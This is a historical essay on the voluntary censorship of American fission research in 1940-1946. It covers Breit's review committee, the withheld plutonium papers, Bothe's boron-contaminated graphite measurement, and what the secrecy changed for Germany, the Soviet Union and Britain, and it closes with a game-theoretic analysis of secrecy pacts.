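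Szilard sought out people who worked on chain reactions and persuaded them one at a time. This method could not stop a paper whose authors did not think they were working on chain reactions. Tate had Szilard's warning of 23 May, but it did not explain how to tell which papers were dangerous, and he had no panel of physicists to ask.

The letter brought protests from scientists interested in fission, some of them as far away as Britain.

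### The Breit committee

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already found a better method. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner, whom he had known for years, had convinced him that secrecy was necessary. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, and had a seat in the physical sciences division of its National Research Council. At a meeting of the division, he spoke in favour of censorship. Some of those present were sceptical, but the council set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of the part dealing with uranium.

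Weart says that the neptunium letter helped to settle the question of secrecy, but it cannot have given Breit the idea for his proposal, which Smyth dates to a meeting in April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June, both before the letter appeared. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* says that Breit made the proposal in the spring and the council formalised the committee in June, which suggests that he spoke in April and that the arrangements took some weeks. The letter probably helped him later, when he was asking editors to cooperate, because he could cite it as a paper that a reviewer would have stopped.

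Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the parent body, the council's Reference Committee, which covered every field of possible military interest. Breit's subcommittee on uranium consisted of Breit, Briggs, Pegram, Wigner, Harold Urey of Columbia and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. Szilard, who had separately asked Urey to try to set up such a committee, was not a member.

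Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative and proposed a procedure:

1. An editor who received a paper on fission, and doubted whether to print it, sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart.
2. Breit usually posted it to all the members of the subcommittee, who sent back their comments.
3. He told the editor what they had decided. If they thought the paper harmless, the journal printed it.
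4. If they thought it sensitive, the journal held it, and only a limited number of people working on the subject saw copies.
5. Breit expected to publish the held papers eventually, as a book or in some other form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Much of this, including the dated manuscripts and the private circulation, came from the pact proposed in 1939. Breit added a panel of six named scientists to decide what was dangerous. The panel could also release papers, so a harmless paper was delayed only a few weeks.

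The weak point was the first step, which relied on an editor to notice that a paper might be sensitive. An editor who sent Breit only papers on fission itself, rather than everything involving uranium, might still have printed the neptunium letter.

Weart writes that a few people had doubts, but the editors and other leading scientists agreed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but now felt that the country was "in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were by then pursuing what remained of the French army. Within a few weeks of Breit's first letters, no American journal was printing sensitive work on fission, and within a year 237 journals in every field of defence research had joined the wider scheme.

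The censorship was voluntary. Smyth, a Princeton physicist who worked on the bomb project, congratulated his colleagues on their "complete cooperation". He was not a neutral witness, but neither he nor Weart mentions a physicist who refused.

The Berkeley laboratory, which had published its discovery of neptunium (element 93) without hesitation, soon made a far more sensitive discovery and kept it secret. In December 1940 a group there under Glenn Seaborg produced element 94, later named plutonium, by bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen. Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946) reported the first evidence in *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, a letter that reached the *Physical Review* on 28 January 1941, and three of them confirmed it in another letter in March. The journal withheld both letters from publication. The proof that Turner had been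 right and slow neutrons do split plutonium dates from the same months, according to Seaborg's *The Plutonium Story*.

The physicists kept their results secret, but the Academy and the Research Council publicly announced the "voluntary censorship." TIME reported the announcement, adding that atom-smashing research at Berkeley had become secret and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice.

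### From voluntary to official secrecy

Weart describes the censorship as the work of physicists alone, "with no government participation". The government gave it no legal basis, but from the summer of 1940 nearly the same people decided what uranium research the government should fund and what the journals should print. Briggs ran a federal bureau and chaired the president's committee on uranium. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed that committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, which the engineer Vannevar Bush had founded to organise military science. Smyth lists seven members of the reconstituted uranium committee, and five of them, Briggs, Pegram, Urey, Beams and Breit, also sat on the six-man panel that was screening papers.

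Wigner was the only reviewer left off the government committee, because of his origin. On 15 June, the date of the issue with the neptunium letter, Briggs met with his technical advisers in Washington. Szilard recalled Briggs announcing that the group would dissolve when the meeting ended. If the government spent a large sum and uranium proved useless, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward if the advice had come from people who were not longtime American citizens. Szilard and Fermi were not citizens at all, and Wigner had not been one for long. Wigner wrote Briggs a very polite letter offering to work on any defence problem except uranium. He still remained one of Breit's reviewers, and Breit, with Briggs's permission, kept consulting him and Teller about the research.

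Government money then did more than the reviewers to keep fission research out of the journals. Columbia got a $40,000 contract from 1 November 1940, and Szilard went on the payroll at $4,000 a year. By November 1941 the Briggs committee had approved sixteen projects, worth about $300,000 in all, at universities, companies and government laboratories. Results now went into numbered reports for the committee, and Szilard's reactor paper became Report A-55. According to the National Academies history, with publication almost at a standstill, the committee was the only channel through which American nuclear scientists could exchange information.

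As more physicists took up war work, they wrote fewer papers that needed screening. Smyth says the number reaching the Reference Committee fell almost to nothing. Physicists also presented fewer papers at conferences. TIME (1942) counted 50 at an American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore, where there would usually have been 150 or more.

The physicists also lost control of the policy. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt agreed with Bush to limit discussion of it to six people, none of them a physicist: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff, Bush, and the chemist James Conant. In 1942 the army took over the work as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Wilson (2021) describes how the scientists' scheme quickly gave way to formal rules and strict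 compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs.

At Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory that opened in New Mexico in 1943, the colour of a badge showed how much its wearer was allowed to know. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, people with white badges could learn the technical secrets they needed for their work, while those with yellow badges, such as guards, could enter the technical areas but could not be told anything classified. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, softened the rule by holding a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge.

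Breit's committee had tried to keep results from outsiders while circulating them among the physicists who could use them. Groves wanted to keep them from most of the physicists too. By 1943 the voluntary system had almost nothing left to do, but it never formally ended, and Smyth found it still nominally in effect, in a modified form, in June 1945.

### The held papers in print

*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024), which draws on letters in the American Physical Society's archives, reports that on 5 March 1946 Tate listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war. This is the nearest thing to a count of the withheld papers, but the true total was probably higher, because the list covered only Tate's own journal and would not have included work that went straight into secret reports.

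Tate was sending the papers to be printed, but he offered Edward Condon, the society's president, a chance to stop him. Condon replied three weeks later. He agreed that more delay would only hinder research, but because of the "spy scare hysteria" he wanted Tate to check with Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification. Tate told Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters and that he thought they contained nothing Smyth's report had not already indicated.

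Tolman answered on 4 April that such an article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor was legally required to consult anyone. But he warned that publishing might still break the Espionage Act, and that a prudent man would get advice from the army officer in charge of declassification. It is not clear whether Tate did so. Many of the papers came out in the April 1946 issue, including the first two letters on plutonium, more than five years after their authors submitted them.

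Breit's promise to the authors was mostly kept. The journal printed the first plutonium letter with the date it arrived and a note that the authors had withheld it voluntarily. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their discoveries. Another plutonium paper from 1941 appeared later in 1946, but according to a note quoted by Bernstein, its authors had to cut parts to meet the new declassification rules.

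Szilard had more trouble. When Tate asked about the reactor paper in April 1946, Szilard replied that he was anxious to publish it, but that an author should not have to decide whether national defence allowed his own paper to appear. He studied the army's declassification guide, concluded that the paper contained nothing secret, and sent in a shortened version with new notes. In July Tate replied that the editors would print only the original. Szilard agreed, but by August he had received a letter from the army asking him not to publish yet, with a mention of Patent Office objections that he said he did not understand. The paper eventually got a number as a declassified Manhattan Project report.

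## What withholding changed in Germany, the Soviet Union and Britain

Fermi's value for neutron absorption in carbon, about 3 millibarns, is more likely to have affected the war than anything else American physicists withheld in 1940. German physicists later got a much higher value and gave up graphite as a moderator. Weart thinks Fermi's number could have changed the direction of their work. He says the same of Soviet physicists, who did not at first take carbon seriously, and of the British.

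Without graphite, Germany depended on heavy water, in which a rare heavy isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen. Only one plant in the world, in Norway, made it in quantity, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged that plant. The last German reactor experiment, early in 1945, came close to a chain reaction with about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water. The first American heavy-water reactor used about 6,300 kilograms, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

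Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate who worked out the Uranverein's reactor theory, blamed the choice on Walther Bothe, the Heidelberg physicist who had measured the graphite. Heisenberg said in 1967 that Bothe had left air between the blocks and that nitrogen in the air had absorbed neutrons. The story persisted, and in 2016 Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the bomb, said that the measurement "may have diverted the German bomb program".

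In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2025), Park, Herzele and Koeth quote Rhodes and disagree with him. They translated the German wartime reports, recalculated the results with modern data, and concluded that Germany could not have built a graphite reactor, whatever its physicists believed about carbon.

### How Bothe measured carbon

In December 1939 Heisenberg estimated that carbon had an absorption cross section of 3 millibarns, the same value Fermi later found by experiment. Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in Berlin, calculated that a reactor of uranium and carbon would stop multiplying neutrons if the true figure reached 7.8 millibarns. Bothe first tried to measure the cross section in June 1940, using a cube of uneven, rather dirty graphite. The result was inconclusive but encouraging, and he recommended further experiments.

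In January 1941 Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen tried again with electrographite from Siemens, probably the purest carbon made in bulk in Germany. They wanted to find its diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them.

Bothe and Jensen built a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source at its centre and lowered it into a tank of water. Some neutrons escaped into the water, slowed down and drifted back into the graphite. To separate these from the rest, Bothe and Jensen measured the density of slow neutrons inside the sphere twice, once with the sphere bare and once with a layer of cadmium around it to stop the returning neutrons. The difference between the two readings was due only to neutrons coming back from the water.

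If graphite absorbed nothing, this difference would be the same everywhere in the sphere. The more it absorbs, the fewer returning neutrons reach the middle. Bothe and Jensen found 1.36 times as many at 50 centimetres from the centre as at 6 centimetres, which corresponds to a diffusion length of about 36 centimetres. They could then calculate the absorption cross section:

σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

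Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, N the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, σₛ the scattering cross section and L the diffusion length. The formula includes scattering because neutrons that bounce more often do not travel as far, even if nothing absorbs them. With 8.4 × 10^22 atoms per cubic centimetre, a scattering cross section of 4 barns and a diffusion length of 36 centimetres, it gives an absorption cross section of about 9.1 millibarns. Park and colleagues give Bothe's result as 9.2 millibarns.

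That figure was for the graphite, including its impurities. To find how much of the absorption the impurities caused, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash. If impurities in the ash had caused all the absorption beyond Heisenberg's 3 millibarns, a disc of the ash should have stopped about 25 per cent of the neutrons, but it stopped only about 7 per cent. They therefore subtracted only 1.7 millibarns for impurities and got 7.5, give or take 1, for pure carbon. This was so close to Höcker's limit that Bothe concluded carbon would hardly work as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched.

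### The boron in the graphite

Bothe made two mistakes, and the first was to copy Heisenberg's scattering cross section of 4 barns. The modern value for an experiment like Bothe's is 4.93 barns. Bothe divided by this cross section, so correcting it lowers his result by about a fifth. With a more exact diffusion length as well, Park and colleagues get 7.7 millibarns. Fermi used nearly the same wrong value, so his figures need a similar correction.

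The second mistake concerned boron. Wilhelm Hanle, the Göttingen physicist whose talk on a "uranium burner" had helped start the German effort in 1939, examined the Siemens graphite with a spectroscope. In April 1941 he reported that it contained between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms. By March 1942 he had narrowed the figure to about 7 and found a trace of cadmium.

For the neutrons in Bothe's sphere, a boron atom has a cross section of about 619 barns, nearly 200,000 times that of a carbon atom, so even seven boron atoms per million added about 4.3 millibarns. Of the total of 7.7 millibarns, pure carbon accounts for 3.2 and cadmium for most of the rest. Hanle's analysis and Bothe's corrected measurement agree almost exactly, although the two men used entirely different methods.

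Hanle also suggested that Bothe had found so little absorption in the ash because boron can form a volatile oxide, so some of it could have escaped with the smoke. Bothe had considered whether impurities could escape this way but thought it very unlikely, since the makers had already heated the graphite far more strongly than he did. A spectroscopist in Berlin had also found no boron in an earlier sample. Nobody fully understood how boron escapes from burning graphite until after the war.

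Heisenberg's explanation does not hold up. Bothe described the sphere as tightly packed, and Park and colleagues calculate that just 1 per cent of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns.

Bothe's measurement was thus roughly right for the graphite he had, but wrong by more than a factor of two for pure carbon. This helps to explain why one specialist, Reed, has judged it both ways. In *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020), he wrote that unrecognised impurities had made the measurement mistaken, and that the resulting decision set the German programme back "irreparably". Six years later, the article on Hitler's bomb, which he wrote with two others, called the same measurement "absolutely correct" and the choice of heavy water correct too. That article goes too far on the measurement, since Bothe did get pure carbon wrong. But whether his mistake did any damage depends on whether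 Germany could have made better graphite.

### Why purer graphite was hard to get

Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, a residue of coal or oil, to more than 2,000 degrees. A hotter furnace drives off most metals but leaves the boron behind. The only practical remedy in the 1940s was to start with coke low in boron, and the best coke came from petroleum.

Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements for several graphites. The figures are absorption cross sections in millibarns.

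| Material | Wartime value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, standard grade (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite (DCC) | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer Carbon | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, reactor grade (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe); 3.0, later 4.9 (Fermi) | 3.2 |

The impurities in the Siemens graphite absorbed about five times as many neutrons as those in the graphite the Americans finally made for their first reactor. Even the ordinary American grades were better than the best German one.

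The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. Fermi's value of 3.0 was almost right for carbon, but he had measured commercial graphite, which must have absorbed more neutrons, and Park and colleagues think errors in his method hid the difference. In January 1941 he measured the ash of some Speer graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected. Bothe faced the same puzzle that month. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping as vapour. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, replied that any such loss would be small, and the company declined to do the research needed to make boron-free graphite.

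The solution came partly by luck. The Speer company, trying to make electrodes that conducted better, had discovered that coke from the Kendall refinery in Pennsylvania was exceptionally pure. In May 1942 Fermi tested graphite made from it and found that each generation of neutrons would produce 0.995 times as many in the next. A larger pile with slightly cleaner graphite would raise that figure above 1. The government then gave the work its highest production priority, National Carbon ran its furnaces hotter and for longer, and Fermi achieved a chain reaction on 2 December.

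Siemens used imported American petroleum coke until the supply stopped in January 1940. It later turned to coke made from coal, and the quality fell. Park and colleagues have little direct evidence of what went into the graphite blocks Bothe tested, because the records in Berlin came under Soviet occupation, so the link between the lost imports and the boron in those blocks is an inference. They have stronger evidence for the general shortage. By 1941 Germany did not have enough coke for its steel, and a reactor would have needed hundreds of tonnes of graphite.

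In February 1942 the Army Ordnance Office, which ran the Uranverein, reviewed the project. It already knew about the boron and accepted that pure carbon probably absorbed less than Bothe had found. But it considered carbon of higher purity "practically impossible" to produce and stayed with heavy water. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, similarly concluded in 1990 that officials knew of Hanle's work and chose heavy water because pure graphite would cost too much. In his view, Heisenberg and his circle made Bothe a scapegoat after they learned the Americans had succeeded with graphite.

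One objection comes from Koester (1980), who defended Bothe's experiment in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944* but calculated that a reactor with Bothe's graphite would have been possible. Park and colleagues answer that it would have been impractically larger than Fermi's, which took about 350 tonnes of graphite. Another objection comes from a former director of the Siemens works, who told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time if anyone had asked. He may have meant a small batch from a hotter furnace, but that graphite would still have contained boron.

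Germany also had other sources of carbon. In March 1940 Hanle found almost no boron in carbon made from sugar, and his superior Georg Joos proposed that a factory make a few kilograms for testing. That spring Paul Harteck of Hamburg tried dry ice (solid carbon dioxide), but he had too little uranium. Kant thinks Harteck's experiment might have led to a chain reaction before Fermi's if he had been given enough material. That seems optimistic, since Fermi needed some 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide even with good graphite, and Germany made less than 14 tonnes of the metal in the whole war.

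### What is left of the claim for secrecy

If the *Physical Review* had printed Fermi's measurement for carbon in the summer of 1940, Bothe could have compared it with his own in January 1941, and he would probably have looked harder for an impurity. But he already had Heisenberg's estimate of 3 millibarns, which matched Fermi's measurement, and Hanle pointed to the boron only three months after Bothe's report. Publication might have corrected the Germans' mistake about carbon between a few months and a year sooner.

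A firm American figure would not have given the Germans coke, but it might have persuaded someone to look for a cleaner source in 1940, while Germany was winning and before the shortages grew worse. That possibility is hard to rule out, but it is a much weaker claim than Weart's suggestion that the number could have changed the course of the war. Weart, writing in 1976, relied for the German side on Bothe's report and on David Irving's book, which repeated Heisenberg's version.

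German physicists did see a value of 3 millibarns for carbon in print. In 1942 the army's Kurt Diebner published it in a table of neutron data and credited it to Bothe. It was actually Heisenberg's estimate, and Bothe later blamed a printing error. The army had already made its choice by then, and there is no sign that the table led anyone to reconsider graphite.

### Plutonium

Turner's letter about uranium-238, which Szilard persuaded him to hold back at the end of May 1940, looked even more dangerous than the value for carbon. On 17 July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's in Berlin, wrote a secret report containing much the same idea.

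Kant notes that Weizsäcker's report discussed only element 93, neptunium, which would have been a poor choice for a bomb because it decays into plutonium with a half-life of 2.3 days. Ord, however, takes the date of the report as the date when Germany worked out the plutonium bomb.

McMillan and Abelson had given that half-life in their letter on neptunium, which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 June. Weizsäcker had probably not seen the letter when he wrote his report, since he would hardly have proposed element 93 if he had read it. He did see it later. The army's review of February 1942 mentions element 94 in an appendix, with a reference to his recollection of the American letter, and Popp and colleagues say that the letter corrected his thinking. They also write that German scientists learned of element 94 from it in June, which seems too early for Weizsäcker at least.

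Weizsäcker probably thought of the general principle himself and learned the right element from Berkeley's neptunium letter. The *Physical Review* had printed that letter but withheld the principle, which he could work out on his own. Ord writes that countries which could have used the letter seem not to have noticed it at the time. This was true of the Soviet Union but not of Germany.

Friedrich Houtermans arrived at the idea of plutonium by another route. He was a German communist who had fled to the Soviet Union, spent more than two years in Stalin's prisons and been handed over to the Gestapo in 1940. After his release he worked in a private laboratory near Berlin. According to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (Tucci, 2024), he wrote a report in August 1941 predicting that slow neutrons would split element 94, now called plutonium. He saw that plutonium would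 be easier to obtain than uranium-235. He drew on the theory of fission that Bohr and John Wheeler had published in 1939 and on the Paris and Columbia papers about secondary neutrons that Szilard had tried to keep out of print.

Members of the Uranverein received copies of Houtermans's report, but little came of it. Houtermans's biographer, Edoardo Amaldi, thought this was because it never reached the political and military leaders. They might not have done much with it anyway. The opening and closing pages of the army's review praised element 94 as a possible explosive, but Popp and colleagues found no sign of any work on it in the technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports.

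German physicists could predict what plutonium would do but could not make any to test. Kurt Starke, a chemist in Berlin, isolated element 93 independently by May 1941 and published the discovery the next year. He looked for plutonium, element 94, in 1943 and 1944 with Joliot's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, in occupied Paris, but did not find it. In 1939 nine of the world's fourteen working cyclotrons were in the United States, and Germany had none.

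The papers that Seaborg's group withheld in 1941 therefore probably mattered more than Turner's. By late May of that year the group had made a tiny sample of plutonium and shown that slow neutrons split it more readily than uranium-235. A good physicist could have repeated Turner's reasoning from the published theory of fission, but nobody in Germany could have obtained Seaborg's result without a cyclotron. If the *Physical Review* had printed it in the spring of 1941, the army's reviewers would have had experimental evidence about element 94 the following winter, instead of a prediction.

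### Whether there was a German bomb project to slow down

Popp and colleagues dispute the assumption behind all this, that somebody in Germany was trying to build a bomb. They argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. The Uranverein was a modest scientific study of a new source of energy, with a wartime budget of perhaps 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

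They compare Germany's resources with those the Manhattan Project used. Separating enough uranium-235 took about two-thirds of the American project's money and labour, an effort they consider completely beyond Germany. They think Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun a determined project by about the middle of 1940. Weizsäcker had his idea at about that time, but no such project began.

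Walker reads the same records differently. In his 1990 article, he called the German effort a nuclear weapons programme whose first stage was to find out whether a reactor could produce energy and explosive material. The army's experts recommended expanding it to an industrial scale, but the army refused because it did not expect a bomb in time for the war. In his book *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), which Popp and colleagues quote, he says that whether the scientists tried to build a bomb depends on what "trying" means. They did not make the enormous industrial effort a bomb required, but they worked as hard as they could with what they had.

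Popp and colleagues sharply dispute that last point. A bomb has to use fast neutrons, because a reaction with slow ones blows the uranium apart before much of it has split. Popp's group found no German work on how fast neutrons split uranium-235, and no serious calculation of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Heisenberg and nine colleagues were interned in England when they heard about Hiroshima, and secret recordings of their conversations show how little they understood about how such a weapon worked.

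Popp and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the German research was a bomb project. It is hard to call it one when nobody in it had worked out the size of the bomb. But Walker is right that the army paid for the research with weapons in mind and that the scientists knew it. Both sides agree that Germany never made an industrial effort and that the army decided against one because of time, money and the state of the war. Those facts matter most for judging secrecy.

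The withheld American papers had little to do with that decision. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle was that Germany had nothing like the memorandum Frisch and Peierls wrote in Birmingham in March 1940, which explained how a bomb would work and how little uranium-235 it might take. Officials who read it could see what they would be paying for. The memorandum may well have been the most valuable secret of 1940, but Szilard's pact and Breit's committee played no part in keeping it from Germany, because Frisch and Peierls sent it secretly to the British government and never submitted it to a journal.

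Physicists in America and Britain could not know how little the Germans were doing, but they had some clues. German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the journals in the first years of the war and was reassured. In March 1944 Oppenheimer examined a German paper on uranium that seemed to show great ignorance, though he warned that it could be feigned.

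### Flerov and the missing papers

Soviet physicists drew the opposite conclusion about the United States from the same kind of evidence. In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. They reported this spontaneous fission in the *Physical Review*, and no American responded.

Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that spring to urge a Soviet project.

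Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, reportedly said later that the lack of any American response was one of several things that convinced the Soviets a bomb was under way. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes this account second-hand, through the American physicist Herbert York. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which is probably too early, because American journals printed letters on fission until that June.

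The censorship had therefore revealed that the Americans were pursuing a bomb. Ord points out that this was worth knowing, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on a bomb when nobody knew whether it was feasible. Breit's committee could hardly have avoided revealing it. The committee might have let through more harmless papers on fission to make research seem normal, but physicists who had moved to secret work had little time to write them.

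Flerov's letter did not start a large project by itself. Germany had invaded the year before, and the Soviet government had made uranium a low priority. Spies were also reporting on the British and American work. Ord says the Soviets expanded their programme in 1942, but even in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists. Flerov could tell from the journals that the Americans were hiding something, but he could not learn from them how to build a reactor.

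In that respect secrecy worked better against the Soviet Union than against Germany, at least for a while. Soviet physicists had independently worked out that graphite was a good moderator, and Ord says they published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. But they considered only reactors in which uranium and moderator were evenly mixed. They correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, and put the idea aside.

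Szilard and Fermi had realised in July 1939 that it was better to set uranium in the graphite in lumps than to mix the two evenly. Uranium-238 is most likely to capture neutrons while they are slowing down, and with lumps, more of the neutrons slow down in the graphite, away from the uranium. After the Soviets learned through espionage in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium, they considered uneven arrangements and found the right one almost immediately. Szilard's withheld paper on uranium and graphite might have led them to it three years earlier, although they would still have been short of uranium.

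Soviet physicists also missed the neptunium letter when a leading journal published it. According to Ord, they looked it up only three years later, in 1943, after Soviet spies had told them about plutonium.

Weart's *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977) examines the four-factor formula, an idea that several isolated groups needed at once. Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it independently at least six times. The formula gives the number of neutrons in each generation of a chain reaction for every one in the generation before. Its factors are the number of neutrons released for each one the fuel absorbs, a small increase from fissions caused by fast neutrons, the share of neutrons that escape capture while slowing down, and the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the fuel rather than the moderator.

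Secrecy could not keep such a formula from anyone who needed it. But Weart found that most of the groups ignored the formula once they had it, and that only two combined it with experiments. Its last factor depends on how many neutrons the moderator absorbs, so a group with the formula still needed a good measurement of carbon's absorption and a supply of clean graphite.

### Britain, and what secrecy cost the Allies

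The British also rejected graphite by mistake. Weart attributes this to Halban and Kowarski, who escaped to England when France fell and brought the Paris group's commitment to heavy water. Ord says the British made a faulty measurement of their own, perhaps because of impurities, and corrected it only when the Americans told them. The two explanations are compatible, since physicists who already preferred heavy water had little reason to repeat a discouraging measurement of graphite.

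Fermi's number would have been more useful in Britain than in Germany. British physicists had no quick way to discover their mistake, whereas Hanle discovered Bothe's within three months. The damage was limited, because the British were relying mainly on uranium-235 for a bomb and did not need a reactor to make it. But they were slow to learn about plutonium. Ord dates the British version of Turner's idea to early 1941, more than six months after Turner sent his letter to Szilard. Weizsäcker already had his incomplete version by then.

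Information also moved poorly from Britain to the United States. American physicists did not seriously consider a bomb using fast neutrons until the British explained it to them. In May 1941 an official committee under the physicist Arthur Compton was still writing about bombs that used slow neutrons, although American scientists had been allowed into British meetings on the subject. When the British sent a full report on how to make a uranium bomb, Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant of Birmingham flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and told Ernest Lawrence about the results himself.

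Briggs's own secrecy caused that failure, not journal censorship. The report was secret in any case, and he was entitled to show it to his committee, but he kept it from the people who could have used it.

Secrecy also hampered the search for clean graphite, though on a smaller scale. Staff at National Carbon could only guess what Szilard wanted it for. Szilard was arguing with MacPherson about boron, unaware that MacPherson had a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and knew how strongly boron absorbs neutrons. If the two had been able to talk openly about reactors in January 1941, the company might have taken the problem more seriously before Washington ordered it to in 1942.

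Szilard came to think that secrecy had slowed the Allies, and after the war he complained that it had kept people who knew different parts of the problem from putting them together. Weart notes that Szilard and Teller both later argued strongly for open publication. For Szilard this was only a partial reversal, because his 1939 proposal would have sent Fermi's measurement of carbon to Britain in manuscript. The American censorship of 1940 instead kept such results, in Weart's words, "within its own borders".

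## Whether a few researchers can hold back a discovery when one group refuses

Joliot told Szilard in April 1939 that an agreement on secrecy would work only if it covered every laboratory that could do the same research. If he was right, any one group could defeat the plan by refusing, and a group that expected a refusal had no reason to keep its own results secret. The plan did collapse without Joliot's group in Paris. But in 1940 American physicists kept their results secret even though Soviet physicists, whom nobody had asked to join, went on publishing.

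### How much trust a pact needs

Game theorists call this kind of problem an assurance game. Everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates while another refuses does worse than if he had refused too. Each player's choice therefore depends on how sure he is that the others will cooperate.

Withholding a result can require considerable confidence in other laboratories, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose six laboratories are working on the same dangerous measurement. Each gets 10 points if all six withhold the result. A laboratory that publishes gets 4, whatever the others do. A laboratory that withholds while another publishes gets 0, because it has given up the credit without keeping the result secret. If q is the chance that all five others will withhold, a laboratory that withholds gets 10 × q on average, which is more than 4 only if q is above 40 per cent.

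If five colleagues are each 80 per cent likely to keep quiet, the chance that all five will do so is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, and the laboratory does better to publish. If each is 90 per cent likely to keep quiet, the chance rises to 59 per cent and the laboratory does better to withhold. The better choice switches from publishing to withholding when each colleague's reliability reaches about 83 per cent. A pact can therefore fail even when everyone in it wants it to succeed, because they trust one another slightly too little.

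The number of rivals matters as much as their reliability. A laboratory with one rival needs to be only 40 per cent sure that the rival will keep quiet. With ten rivals who are each 90 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them will keep quiet is 35 per cent, which is too low. In early 1939 probably only Columbia and Paris were close to counting the neutrons from fission. The French thought they had many competitors, partly because Fermi had told them so. They might have accepted a pact between two laboratories but refused one among a dozen.

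Szilard's plan to have journals record the date of each paper would have reduced the harm to a laboratory that kept a pact others broke. If such a laboratory got 2 instead of 0, it would need to be only 25 per cent sure that all the others would withhold their results. Five colleagues who were each 80 per cent likely to do so would then be enough.

All this assumes that a laboratory would rather have every group stay silent than be the only one to publish, which may not have been true of the French. Jungk's *Heller als tausend Sonnen* (1956), a history of the atomic scientists based largely on interviews, quotes an unnamed member of the Paris group who said they needed publicity to get more money from the government. When the group finished its first paper on 8 March, Kowarski took it to Le Bourget airport and watched it go into the London mailbag.

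If publishing while everyone else kept quiet was worth 12 to the French, they would have published even if they were certain that the others would stay silent. That would have made the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do. Somebody would have had to make silence more rewarding, perhaps by finding the French another source of money, since more reliable partners would not have helped.

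It is hard to tell which of the two games the French were playing. Joliot's letter of 19 April, in which he accepted the principle and asked for wider membership, fits an assurance game. His colleagues' later remarks about money and fame fit a prisoner's dilemma better. Members of the group may also have wanted different things.

### Fermi and Bohr on futility

Fermi and Bohr made the more basic objection that secrecy would achieve little even if everyone joined. In the example, this would lower the payoff for universal silence. If that payoff were only 5, a laboratory would have to be 80 per cent sure that all the others would withhold their results, which would require each of five colleagues to be about 96 per cent reliable.

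Fermi argued that there was no secret left once the French had reported neutrons from fission. Bohr doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts. He also objected on principle because, according to Ord, he believed that the world's progress depended on science being completely open and above national disputes.

Fermi was right that nobody could take back the French discovery, but physicists had yet to learn most of what a country needed to know to build a bomb. Weart points out that this knowledge came from several discoveries, and lists the main ones. By the spring of 1939 physicists had published the discovery of fission, the release of neutrons, their approximate number, and the role of uranium-235. They had not yet worked out that a reactor would run with a suitable moderator, that carbon was suitable, that a reactor would make plutonium, or that a country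 could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. They worked these out between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, and most of the findings stayed unpublished.

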